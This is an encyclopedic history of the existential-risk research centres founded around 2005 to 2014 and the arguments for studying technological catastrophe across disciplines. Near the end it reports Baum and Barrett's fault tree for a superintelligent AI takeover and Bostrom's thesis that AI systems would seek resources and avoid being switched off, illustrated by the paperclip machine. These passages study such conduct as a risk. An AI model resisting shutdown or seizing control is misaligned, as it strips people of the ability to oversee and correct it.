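# The existential-risk research centres of 2012 to 2014 and the case for studying technological catastrophe across disciplines

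## Existential risk as a research subject before 2012

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Between 2012 and 2014, a small group of philosophers, scientists and technology entrepreneurs founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts to study and reduce such risks, especially those from new technology. Both built on the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set up at Oxford in 2005. The founders believed that such dangers fall between academic disciplines, and that people who study them side by side will notice things that specialists miss.

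People worried about the end of humanity long before these centres existed, and physicists had campaigned over nuclear weapons since 1945. The idea that nuclear war, engineered disease, asteroid impacts and badly designed machines belong to a single subject was newer and took hold in the 2000s.

### Two definitions

The field's usual definition comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He compared risks by their scope (how many people an event would affect) and their intensity (how badly it would affect each of them). Car theft is personal in scope and endurable, while genocide is local in scope but "terminal" for its victims. An existential risk is both global and terminal, which means that the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second possibility includes disasters that need not kill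 anyone. Bostrom would count, for example, a world government that used surveillance and mind control to make itself permanent and then stopped all further progress.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a wider and looser term. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) apply it to anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion qualifies, even if it spares some region of the world, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 or costs $10 billion does not. They deliberately set no exact threshold between those figures.

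The influenza pandemic of 1918 meets this second definition but not the first, because it killed tens of millions of people and humanity recovered. An all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia meets both. It would certainly be a global catastrophe, and it might also kill everyone or leave survivors who never managed to rebuild. Bostrom counted a danger as existential as long as nobody could rule out such an outcome. He excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though he did not calculate what it would do to the climate or to harvests elsewhere.

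Bostrom and Ćirković acknowledge that how much worse an existential disaster would be than a catastrophe followed by recovery depends on the weight one gives to people who might live in the future. Other scholars dispute the definition of an existential disaster. The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys several rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, and Schuster and Woods (2021) object in *Endgame Philosophy* that the definition is needlessly strict.

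### Natural and anthropogenic risk

Natural risks would exist without human activity. The standard examples are asteroid impacts and the eruptions of supervolcanoes, which can throw enough material into the air to cool the whole planet. Anthropogenic risks, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence, come from what people do.

There is much better evidence about the frequency of some natural risks than about technological ones. Craters show roughly how often large objects have hit the Earth. Bostrom cited an estimate of one impact every half a million years for objects at least a kilometre across, and thought that human extinction would probably require one three to ten kilometres across. No comparable record exists for viruses designed in a laboratory. He concluded that the greatest existential risks of the next couple of centuries come from advanced civilisation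 itself. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so these hazards are unlikely to cause extinction in the next hundred or two, but this reasoning doesn't apply to things people are doing for the first time. He cautioned that humanity's survival so far may be weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record a history in which an asteroid had sterilised the planet. This kind of bias is called an observation selection effect.

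Some dangers have both natural and human causes. A new disease may arise naturally, but air travel, the food trade and crowded cities affect how far it spreads. Bostrom and Ćirković therefore put pandemics among the unintended consequences of human activity, in a different part of their book from volcanoes and comets.

### Warnings after Hiroshima

On 23 December 1954 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell spoke on BBC radio about what a war with hydrogen bombs would do. The response encouraged him to seek a joint declaration by eminent scientists of different nationalities and politics. Albert Einstein signed the draft on his deathbed, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, and Russell released it in London on 9 July 1955 with eleven signatures.

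Russell and Einstein (1955), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, drew something close to the later distinction between catastrophes humanity could recover from and those that would end it. If a war killed everybody in London, New York and Moscow, they wrote, the world might recover in a few centuries. But the new bombs could spread radioactive dust over a much wider area, and a war fought with many of them "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". They admitted that no one knew how far the dust would travel. They relied on expert opinion, and reported that the experts who knew most were the gloomiest. They wanted a political remedy, the renunciation of war, and asked scientists to hold a conference as a first step.

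That conference took two years to arrange. In 1957 twenty-two delegates met at the retreat of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They included seven Americans, three Soviets and one Chinese delegate. They split into working groups on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibilities of scientists, and chose a committee to keep the meetings going. The Pugwash conferences became an unofficial channel between the Soviet and Western blocs. McMaster University credits them with a crucial role in negotiating the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1995 the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders.

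The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is older than either. The day after the bombing of Hiroshima, the physicist Leo Szilard met other scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, to discuss how to explain science and its implications for humanity to the public. According to the University of Chicago, they had formed the *Bulletin* by September 1945. It introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947. A board of experts moves the clock's hands towards or away from midnight to show how close they think humanity is to destroying the world with its own technology.

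The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) that the clock began as a warning about nuclear weapons and that the board did not consider climate change until 2007. In January 2026 the board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, and called for action on nuclear arsenals, AI and biological threats. The clock was still at 85 seconds in September, when the Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, described it as an assessment of present conditions and not a prediction, according to The Korea Times in *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026). The Bulletin ended up with a list of dangers much like Bostrom's, but it started with nuclear weapons and added the others over several decades.

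### Bostrom's paper and Rees's book

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom started from the outcome rather than the cause. He asked what could end or cripple humanity and sorted the answers into four classes. Three of them refer to a "posthuman" stage, his term for a future in which technology has raised people's abilities far beyond their present limits.

| Class | What happens | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|
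| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden accident or attack | Nuclear war; an engineered virus; a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but can never reach the posthuman stage | A collapsed society cannot rebuild because its ancestors used up the easy coal, oil and ores |
| Shriek | The posthuman stage arrives, in a form that realises very little of what was possible | A small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values |
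| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses what people value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on play or other unproductive pursuits |

The scheme relies heavily on philosophical assumptions. A reader who sees no particular loss in humans staying roughly as they are will not regard every crunch as a disaster, and some of the later criticism of the field starts from this disagreement.

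Bostrom also ranked the bangs by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people are living, badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered pathogen. Asteroids came tenth out of eleven. He offered the order as a basis for discussion. He also wrote that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion, and the paper contains no calculation to support the figure.

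Bostrom argued that people have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error, but nobody could try again after an existential disaster. Protection from such a disaster also benefits everybody, including those who pay nothing towards it, so markets will tend to supply too little. He complained that scholars had done more work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risk, and said the subject would merit very serious attention even if the probability of disaster were about 1 per cent.

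A year later the Cambridge cosmologist Martin Rees published *Our Final Century: Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-first Century?* In a foreword to Bostrom and Ćirković's book, Rees wrote that boiler explosions in the early days of steam were horrible, but there was a limit to the harm they could do. He argued that biotechnology and computer networks remove that limit and put the means of destruction within reach of individuals. He had in mind someone with the mindset of a computer virus writer, and expected the world to face the problem within ten to twenty years. He admitted that he used to regard such questions as something for academics to discuss in their spare moments. He also had doubts about the Doomsday Clock as a metaphor, because some of the new threats might not bring a sudden worldwide catastrophe.

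### The Oxford conference and book of 2008

Rees was one of several people who had written about these dangers while working alone. The philosopher John Leslie had published a book on human extinction in 1996, and the American judge Richard Posner had published one on catastrophe in 2004. Specialists in each danger worked in communities that had little contact with one another.

The Future of Humanity Institute brought some of these people together at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. The institute's surviving programme, *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, lists about twenty lectures, one of them mainly about AI. David Morrison and William Napier spoke on comets and asteroids, John Oxford on the lessons of the 1918 influenza, Joseph Cirincione on nuclear war, and Peter Taylor on insurance.

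The organisers also informally surveyed the participants. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) reports that their median estimate of the probability of human extinction before the end of this century was 19 per cent. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are not a neutral sample, so the figure is best read as a record of what this group believed. Many of the participants stayed for a policy workshop the next day.

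The book appeared in the same month, with twenty-five authors and twenty-two chapters. The opening chapters cover topics common to many dangers, such as biases in human judgement, observation selection effects and the methods of insurers. The other thirteen each cover one danger, and are grouped into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Seth Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, welcomed it as an attempt to bring separate research communities together and thought he could see a new field emerging. He also found some chapters clearly more authoritative than others, and regretted that the book did not cover biodiversity or techniques for assessing expert opinion.

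The contributors disagreed about how serious the dangers were. In the foreword, Rees calls climate change the century's number-one environmental challenge. The climate chapter, as Baum summarises it, concludes that climate change is unlikely to become a global catastrophic risk any time soon, and the chapter on high-energy physics experiments finds no credible risk.

Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls the conference an important milestone in building an academic community. Anders Sandberg worked at the institute and so judges as an insider, but later work by some of the people connected with the book supports his view. Rees co-founded the Cambridge centre. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom the editors thank for useful discussions, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Baum, the reviewer, co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American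 think tank.

### Movements and organisations

The new centres grew up alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape around 2010, largely among Oxford philosophers, and its first main concern was global poverty. Existential risk later became another, and donors from the movement became major funders of research on it.

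Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority today. The case for it rests on the number of people who could still be born. If that number is vast, Bostrom argued, even a small reduction in existential risk has an enormous expected value, meaning the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. People can also want to prevent extinction without being longtermists. In his chapter of the 2008 book, Posner argues for much greater efforts while assuming very little about what humanity's survival is worth.

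An older organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had a narrower subject than the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He then began to fear that future systems would become far more intelligent than people and dangerous to them, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on that danger. Yudkowsky gave the AI lecture at the Oxford conference and wrote the corresponding chapter of the book. In December 2012 the institute sold its name and its annual conference, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For years its researchers worked on how to design an AI that stays friendly to humans as it develops. In January 2024 they announced a shift towards policy and public communication, and they now advocate an international agreement to halt progress towards AI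 smarter than humans.

The Future of Humanity Institute predates the new centres by several years, but it belongs with them because it supplied ideas and people to later organisations.

- **2005:** Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford (closed in 2024)
- **2011:** Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, United States
- **2012:** Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, University of Cambridge
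- **2013:** Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of the Singularity Institute, in Berkeley, California
- **2014:** Future of Life Institute, Massachusetts

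## The founders' argument for studying different dangers together

The founders had several reasons for wanting to study asteroids, pathogens and AI in the same place. The reasons do not depend on one another, so a reader can accept some and reject the rest. Five claims recur in the writings of Bostrom, Rees and Huw Price, the philosopher who founded the Cambridge centre with Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn:

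1. Unprecedented dangers belong to no discipline, so hardly anyone earns a living by studying them.
2. Some of these dangers sound like science fiction, and serious researchers stay away to protect their reputations.
3. Every field that deals with rare disasters faces the same problems of inference.
4. Dangers share causes and consequences, so one measure can protect against several of them.
5. Money and attention are limited, and nobody can divide them sensibly without comparing one danger with another.

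### Dangers without a discipline

In August 2012, ten years after his complaint about the dung fly, Bostrom searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers on dung beetles, Star Trek, zinc oxalate and human extinction, and drew a bar chart of the results. Human extinction had the fewest papers. Schuster and Woods, in *Endgame Philosophy*, give the totals as 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

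Bostrom blamed the gap partly on how universities divide up knowledge. A problem that needs several disciplines is awkward for each of them, and the largest existential risks do not suit what he called "plug-and-play" research methods. He also warned that if more money arrived, researchers might spend too much of it on minor risks that an established discipline could study with familiar methods, and too little on superintelligence, totalitarianism or future synthetic biology.

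Rees was more concerned with the public and its leaders. In *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), an editorial in *Science*, he wrote that people in rich countries worry too much about improbable air crashes, possible carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, and too little about events that have never happened but could devastate the world if they happened even once. He admitted that some of these scenarios might be science fiction, but said others could arrive as unexpectedly as the 2008 financial crisis. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2014), he said that governments and companies were in denial about such risks.

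The beetle chart is weak evidence for all this. A paper on pandemic influenza or nuclear arms control may bear directly on human survival without containing the words "human extinction", and Bostrom's search would have missed it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019), repeated the exercise on Google Scholar for papers since 2018, with 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the search raised the extinction total to 940, and adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Leaving out bare citations reduced the dung beetle total to 1,080, making the extinction total the larger of the two. But a sample showed that the dung beetle papers were relevant and many of those in the extinction total were not.

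Counts like these also leave out work done outside universities, where governments probably spend far more on human survival than on beetles. The post supports Bostrom's claim better with its comparison of students. Someone who wants to study dung beetles can buy some traps and go with a professor to the nearest national park, but in 2019 someone who wanted to study human extinction could find few courses, few reliable methods and hardly any lists of open questions.

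Several of the dangers had specialists long before 2012. Bostrom himself mentioned the environmental scientists, economists and epidemiologists who study global risks. His claim is more convincing for dangers that have no precedent and no discipline of their own, such as superintelligent AI. It has also become less true over time. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, describes two decades of growing scholarship on extinction and global catastrophe.

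### Reputation and the cold-fusion comparison

While they were planning the Cambridge centre in the spring of 2012, Price remarked to Rees that some of its subjects had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important. In Price's account, *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), they then began to think of the centre as a counterweight that would lend Cambridge's good name to neglected dangers, and so help to establish which of them needed attention and which could safely be ignored.

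Price's main example is cold fusion, which is a scientific claim rather than a catastrophe. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that atomic nuclei were fusing at close to room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and "cold fusion" became a byword for bad science. A few researchers, some in respected laboratories, continued to report excess heat.

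Price argues that other scientists had no good reason to ignore these reports. A failure to replicate an experiment justifies only a provisional rejection, so careful positive results ought to reopen the question. The physicists he asked thought cold fusion highly unlikely, but none of them could rule it out on theoretical grounds, because atomic nuclei do hold the energy. Most scientists nevertheless dismissed the new results because cold fusion was regarded as pseudoscience, and it was regarded that way because the replications had failed in 1989. Price calls this circle a reputation trap. Researchers caught in it cannot win acceptance with evidence, since nobody respectable will look at it, and other scientists keep their distance because showing an open mind could damage their own standing.

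He then compares the consequences of two mistakes. A scientist who investigates cold fusion and finds nothing has wasted some time and money, but scientists who wrongly dismiss it may have set back clean energy by a generation. Following the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, Price argues that standards of evidence should reflect such differences. Emergency departments examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, so that they miss very few who are. Criminal courts let some guilty people go so that they convict fewer innocent ones. Price suggests that a 5 per cent chance that cold fusion is real would be ample reason to investigate it. Wrongly dismissing a warning about a new technology can likewise do much more harm than investigating a false one, and the people who give such warnings usually have to speculate from scarce data. Scientists could therefore dismiss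 a real danger in the same way.

But most fringe ideas are on the fringe because they are wrong. Price accepts this, and agrees that reputation usually helps scientists avoid wasting effort. His own record shows how hard it is to pick out the exceptions. He became interested in cold fusion in 2011 through Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor. Rossi's American backer later refused to pay an $89 million success fee, and Price came to see evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with the company. Price had also bet several critics, at long odds, that either Rossi or the Californian company Brillouin Energy would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. In March 2019 he thought it much more likely than not that Brillouin had what it claimed. A few months later, the three physicists who judged the bets decided against him.

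That year a group of university researchers funded by Google also reported that they had searched for cold fusion and found no evidence of it. Price was pleased that Google had thought the search worthwhile. By 2022 he thought the claims of another company, Clean Planet in Japan, were at least 80 per cent likely to be true.

An unlikely idea may still deserve a hearing when the stakes are high, and the judges were more sympathetic to that part of his case. But the example is unfortunate, because Price asked for a hearing on the strength of a 5 per cent chance and later put it at 80 per cent, after a well-funded search had found nothing. A low threshold is useful only to people who can tell a 5 per cent chance from a one-in-a-million chance, and in an unfamiliar field most people can't. False alarms about catastrophe can also do far more harm than a failed experiment. Bostrom warned that speculation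 about catastrophic risks could serve as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. A low threshold is therefore much easier to defend for starting research than for restricting what people may do.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) applied the same reasoning to the public debate about AI. By then politicians in Washington, London and Brussels were discussing whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and to deal with the risks AI already posed. Price saw no need to choose between present and future risks, and objected to the editors' certainty. He argued that anyone who wants to set aside a possible threat to eight billion people must be extremely sure it isn't real. The editors had no body of expertise to match that of the AI scientists whose fears they dismissed.

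Price wanted a stricter safety standard for dangers to the whole species than NASA had for the space shuttle. *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the real risk at about one in 100. Price suggested the standard of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights.

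One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risks often have to work with rough expert judgements. Philosophers call a harder objection "Pascal's mugging": if a tiny chance of a vast disaster is enough to justify action, anyone can block anything by describing a vast enough disaster. Price thinks this is a reasonable point in general, and would respond by asking how expert the people giving the warning are. He denies that it applies to AI, because experts' probabilities are far from tiny. But this will satisfy only readers who trust those experts, and Price acknowledges that there are major figures on both sides. His principle is a good reason to distrust confident dismissals, but nobody can use it to estimate how large the danger is.

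Adrian Currie, a philosopher who worked at the Cambridge centre, is more interested in the incentives of whole scientific communities than in individual reputations. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, he distinguishes "cold" searches, in which researchers work methodically through ideas close to what they already believe, from "hot" ones, in which they jump to distant ideas. He calls a community creative if its members are likely to explore a wide range of solutions, even if they are not adventurous individually. Cautious researchers who start from very different assumptions will explore many ideas between them. Researchers who can't see one another's results may do the same, because they won't all copy the first success.

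Currie argues that the way science is organised today favours cold searches. Existential risks are unprecedented, complex and improbable, so he thinks studying them requires hot ones. He wants each science to have incentives that suit its problems, which would not mean changing every science. He admits that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one, and he calls his account of a better science of existential risk a promissory note. The cold-fusion bets show why that distinction matters, since a centre that welcomes unusual ideas also needs a reliable way to reject bad ones.

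### Rare events and missing data

Geologists who study supervolcanoes and biologists who study engineered viruses have very different training, but neither group can observe the worst case repeatedly and count the results. Bostrom and Ćirković argue that the same problems of method therefore arise across global catastrophic risks. They add that research on the mistakes people make when thinking about risk can improve the assessment of all these risks.

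One of these problems arises when scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, because the calculation itself may be wrong. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the analysis is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose, for illustration, that the analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that one analysis in a thousand is seriously flawed, and that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if this one is flawed. The risk from a flawed analysis is then one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate. Bostrom, who takes the point from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, concludes that most of the risk may lie in the possibility of error. The same reasoning applies to a physics experiment and a genetically altered virus.

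Economists have needed the same kind of number. For a 2006 review of the economics of climate change, the British economist Nicholas Stern and his team had to decide how much weight to give future generations, which depended partly on how likely those generations were to exist. They assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year, which Bostrom notes amounts to 9.5 per cent over a century. They could not have taken the figure from statistical records, because humans have not yet gone extinct.

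Fields that share a problem may not share a solution. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how separate failures combine into an accident, for a takeover by superintelligent AI. In their tree, a catastrophe happens only if someone builds an AI that becomes able to take control and the AI then uses that ability in a harmful way. Each branch divides further. The first, for example, requires that people fail to contain the AI, and the second that they fail to give it safe goals and that nothing deters it.

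Baum and Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, think the fault tree is useful mainly because people have to write down their assumptions to draw it. They accept that any probabilities attached to it will often be uncertain. Risk analysts were drawing fault trees long before there were existential-risk centres, and only someone who understands AI can judge whether the branches are right. The claim about shared methods is stronger where outsiders can spot a mistake that specialists tend to make, such as forgetting that their own calculation might be wrong.

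### Shared causes and shared protection

A large asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war would all throw enormous amounts of soot and fine particles into the atmosphere and affect the global climate. Bostrom and Ćirković give this as one reason to study them together. They also point out that much of the damage from many disasters comes later, through the breakdown of social order, and that this connects subjects as different as nuclear terrorism and pandemics.

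If disasters cause harm in similar ways, the same preparations may help against several of them. Baum and Barrett give the example of food stockpiles and alternative ways of growing food locally, which would help survivors if a war, an asteroid or a volcano blocked the sunlight, or if some other disaster cut supply chains. Spare capacity in factories and transport would help in much the same cases. Such measures can also be funded without knowing exactly how likely each disaster is.

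Preventive measures overlap less across dangers. Deflecting an asteroid does nothing about any other danger. Cleaner energy and farming would reduce several environmental risks but would do little about toxic industrial chemicals. Better relations between countries make every kind of large-scale violence less likely, while a treaty such as New START limits only the nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Each new technology needs its own safe design, although Baum and Barrett mention a proposal for one treaty that would set common rules on laboratory safety and the publication of dangerous research.

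A measure against one danger can make another worse. A superintelligent AI with safe goals might prevent other catastrophes, but one with unsafe goals might cause the greatest catastrophe of all. Baum and Barrett point out that anyone deciding whether to switch such a system on would need to know how dangerous the world would be without it. Judging that would require knowledge of other dangers as well as AI.

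The argument that the same protections help against different dangers is weakest for the dangers that most worried the founders. Stockpiles and spare capacity are useless if the initial catastrophe kills everyone, and Baum and Barrett give a takeover by superintelligent AI and an accident in a physics experiment as examples. Food reserves could help people survive after either a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, so they are a good reason to study those two dangers together, but a poor reason to include AI.

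### Comparing one danger with another

A government with a fixed safety budget has to choose between telescopes, vaccines and research on AI. Bostrom and Ćirković argue that because attention is scarce and protection costs money, somebody has to compare the dangers, and that this is easier when a single field studies them all.

Bostrom also proposed ranking disasters by the future value they would destroy. People often call this the "astronomical waste" argument, after the title of his 2003 paper. His 2013 article begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end a history that might otherwise have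 lasted another billion years.

Bostrom then estimated how many lives that history could contain. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8), a change too small to measure, would therefore save an expected hundred million (10^8) lives. Bostrom regarded this estimate of future lives as conservative. He calculated that there could be at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length if people's descendants settled other parts of the universe and ran minds on computers.

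He derived from this a rule he called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The argument assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and even if present choices determine whether it exists. Many people reject at least one of these assumptions on ethical grounds. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb at best, and noted unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small probabilities.

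Baum and Barrett accept much of the ethics but dispute the ranking. They argue that Parfit took for granted that the surviving 1 per cent would quickly rebuild. If the survivors never did, the war that killed 99 per cent could be almost as bad as extinction. They also criticise Bostrom for writing that the world wars and the influenza of 1918 barely show on a graph of world population. They judge such events by whether they permanently change the course of history, because even a small loss becomes enormous if it lasts for a billion years. By this reasoning, a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction is not obviously better than the certainty of saving one life.

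Bostrom can answer part of this, because he counts a collapse without recovery as an existential catastrophe. But if disasters that leave survivors can be nearly as bad as extinction, the ranking depends on how often societies recover, which researchers cannot determine through philosophy.

Baum and Barrett also offer a way of comparing measures that avoids astronomical numbers. They divide the reduction in the probability of global catastrophe by what the measure costs, and multiply the result by the severity of the catastrophe. If every catastrophe is equally severe, severity cancels out, and a government can look for the combination of measures that reduces the probability most within its budget. The largest danger may not be the best one to spend money on, since there may be no affordable way to reduce it. But this approach treats all global catastrophes as equally bad, which Parfit and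 Bostrom denied. It also requires estimating how much each measure would help, which for AI is largely a matter of judgement.

Members of the public give preventing extinction a lower priority than Bostrom does. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, describes five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants thought that society should devote far more to preventing extinction, but saw it as one important issue among several. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. Participants thought the chance would have to reach about 30 per cent before prevention became the highest priority, whereas on Bostrom's argument a tiny fraction of 1 per cent would be enough.

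### Whether the dangers have enough in common

Someone could accept parts of all five claims and still doubt that asteroids, pathogens and AI make a sensible single subject. The physics of an impact is fairly simple, and astronomers have old craters and surveys of the solar system as evidence. There is no comparable evidence for superintelligent AI, and a virologist's knowledge doesn't help with either impacts or AI. On this view, specialists do the useful work and a general centre can only comment on it.

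Asteroid research shows how much specialists can achieve without studying other dangers, such as viruses or AI. Earlier studies had concluded that only an asteroid at least a kilometre across could cause a cataclysm. In a 2016 study that Baum and Barrett describe, Jason Reinhardt and colleagues also took account of speed, angle and density, and defined a cataclysm as an impact with the energy of at least 200 megatons of TNT. They found that an asteroid only 300 metres across could cause one, and that most of the risk came from objects between 300 metres and a kilometre. This changes what astronomers should look for.

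But a figure in megatons does not show how many people would die or whether the survivors would recover. Baum and Barrett call the aftermath of global catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the subject, and say that researchers have paid more attention to causes than to effects on people. Studying those effects requires knowledge of climate, farming, trade and politics, and many of the findings would apply to several kinds of disaster.

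This is a good argument for a more modest programme than the founders had in mind. Specialists would keep working to prevent each danger, while researchers from several fields studied what happens after a catastrophe and compared the options. AI does not fit easily into the work on recovery. In 2012 the best reasons for including it were that few people were studying its dangers and that many scientists found the subject embarrassing, though both could change.

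### Evidence for and against the claims

The claims make different predictions about what the centres should have achieved.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No discipline owns these dangers | Researchers and funding appeared only after someone created a place for them | Specialists were already doing the work under other names |
| Reputation keeps people away | Scientists took up a shunned subject after respected colleagues endorsed it, and found a real danger | The shunned ideas turned out to be empty, or scientists took them up for other reasons |
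| Fields share problems of method | A technique from one field exposed an error in another field's estimate | General techniques added nothing that specialists could use |
| Dangers share causes and remedies | Joint studies found chains of harm that specialists had missed, or affordable protection against several dangers | Nearly all the useful measures work against a single danger |
| Priorities require comparison | Comparisons changed how governments or donors spent money, and later evidence supported the change | Experts disagree so widely that the ranking depends on whom one asks |

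The absence of a catastrophe would prove little, since humanity could have been lucky. The growth of the field is also hard to interpret. If more people study the dangers of AI now than in 2012, this may be because the centres made the subject respectable or because progress in AI made it hard to ignore. Bostrom's warning about money is easier to check. If established disciplines attract funds as strongly as he feared, research on dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes should have gained the most funding from the new interest in existential risk, and research on AI the least.

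## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

Bostrom had seen at his own institute how funding can influence research. Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training who joined in January 2006 and stayed until it closed, writes that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline. The Future of Humanity Institute had none of these when it started, and it had enough money for three years. It lasted nineteen years, grew to about forty people and closed after a long dispute with the university faculty that housed it.

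### Founding money and borrowed subjects

The first money came from James Martin, who had grown rich in information technology and then wrote about the future. The journalist Tom Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom heard from a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, about Martin's plan to fund such research, and made his case to Oxford's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute.

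The money came through a new school, now the Oxford Martin School, which also had several institutes with narrower topics. Bostrom's group was supposed to look for long-term issues that cut across the others. The school also asked researchers what practical difference their results could make, and helped them reach governments if they had a good answer. But the institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy for hiring and administration.

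At first Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. Much of their work was about human enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or genetic changes to improve people's abilities. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union funded ENHANCE, a project in which the Oxford researchers studied the ethics of improving memory and thinking. Sandberg says they delivered what the grant required and used the time it funded to pursue the questions they really cared about.

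Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. But Sandberg admits that some of this research was done to satisfy a grant. Outside members of appointment panels also favoured candidates whose work other academics would recognise. He quotes a complaint from the period about a vicious circle: without unrestricted money the institute had to chase academic grants, the grants led it into less relevant work, and private donors might then see that work as a reason not to give.

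These years support Bostrom's warning that researchers drift towards whatever established funders will pay for. They also show why a new group might accept such funding anyway. The enhancement money helped keep the researchers together while they organised the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and edited the book. By about 2010 they had begun to wind down the enhancement work, because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and they expected enhancement to matter much less in the coming years than AI or a global catastrophe.

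### The chapter that became "Superintelligence"

In 2009 Bostrom started writing a book about existential risk, with one chapter on AI. Members of the institute had worried about AI for years without making it central to their academic research. As Bostrom worked on the chapter, he found that the problem of machines that could improve themselves was much larger than he had expected, and the chapter became the whole book.

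A study group at the institute discussed drafts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* and wrote papers of its own. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI, where participants received an early manuscript of the book and Demis Hassabis spoke about his new company, DeepMind. Bostrom hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety. The book came out in 2014 and became a bestseller.

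Much of the argument depends on two ideas from a 2012 paper by Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with quite different goals would still have reasons to seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a machine with the job of making paperclips improves itself and then turns the Earth, and eventually parts of space, into paperclip factories, without anyone having given it a hostile goal.

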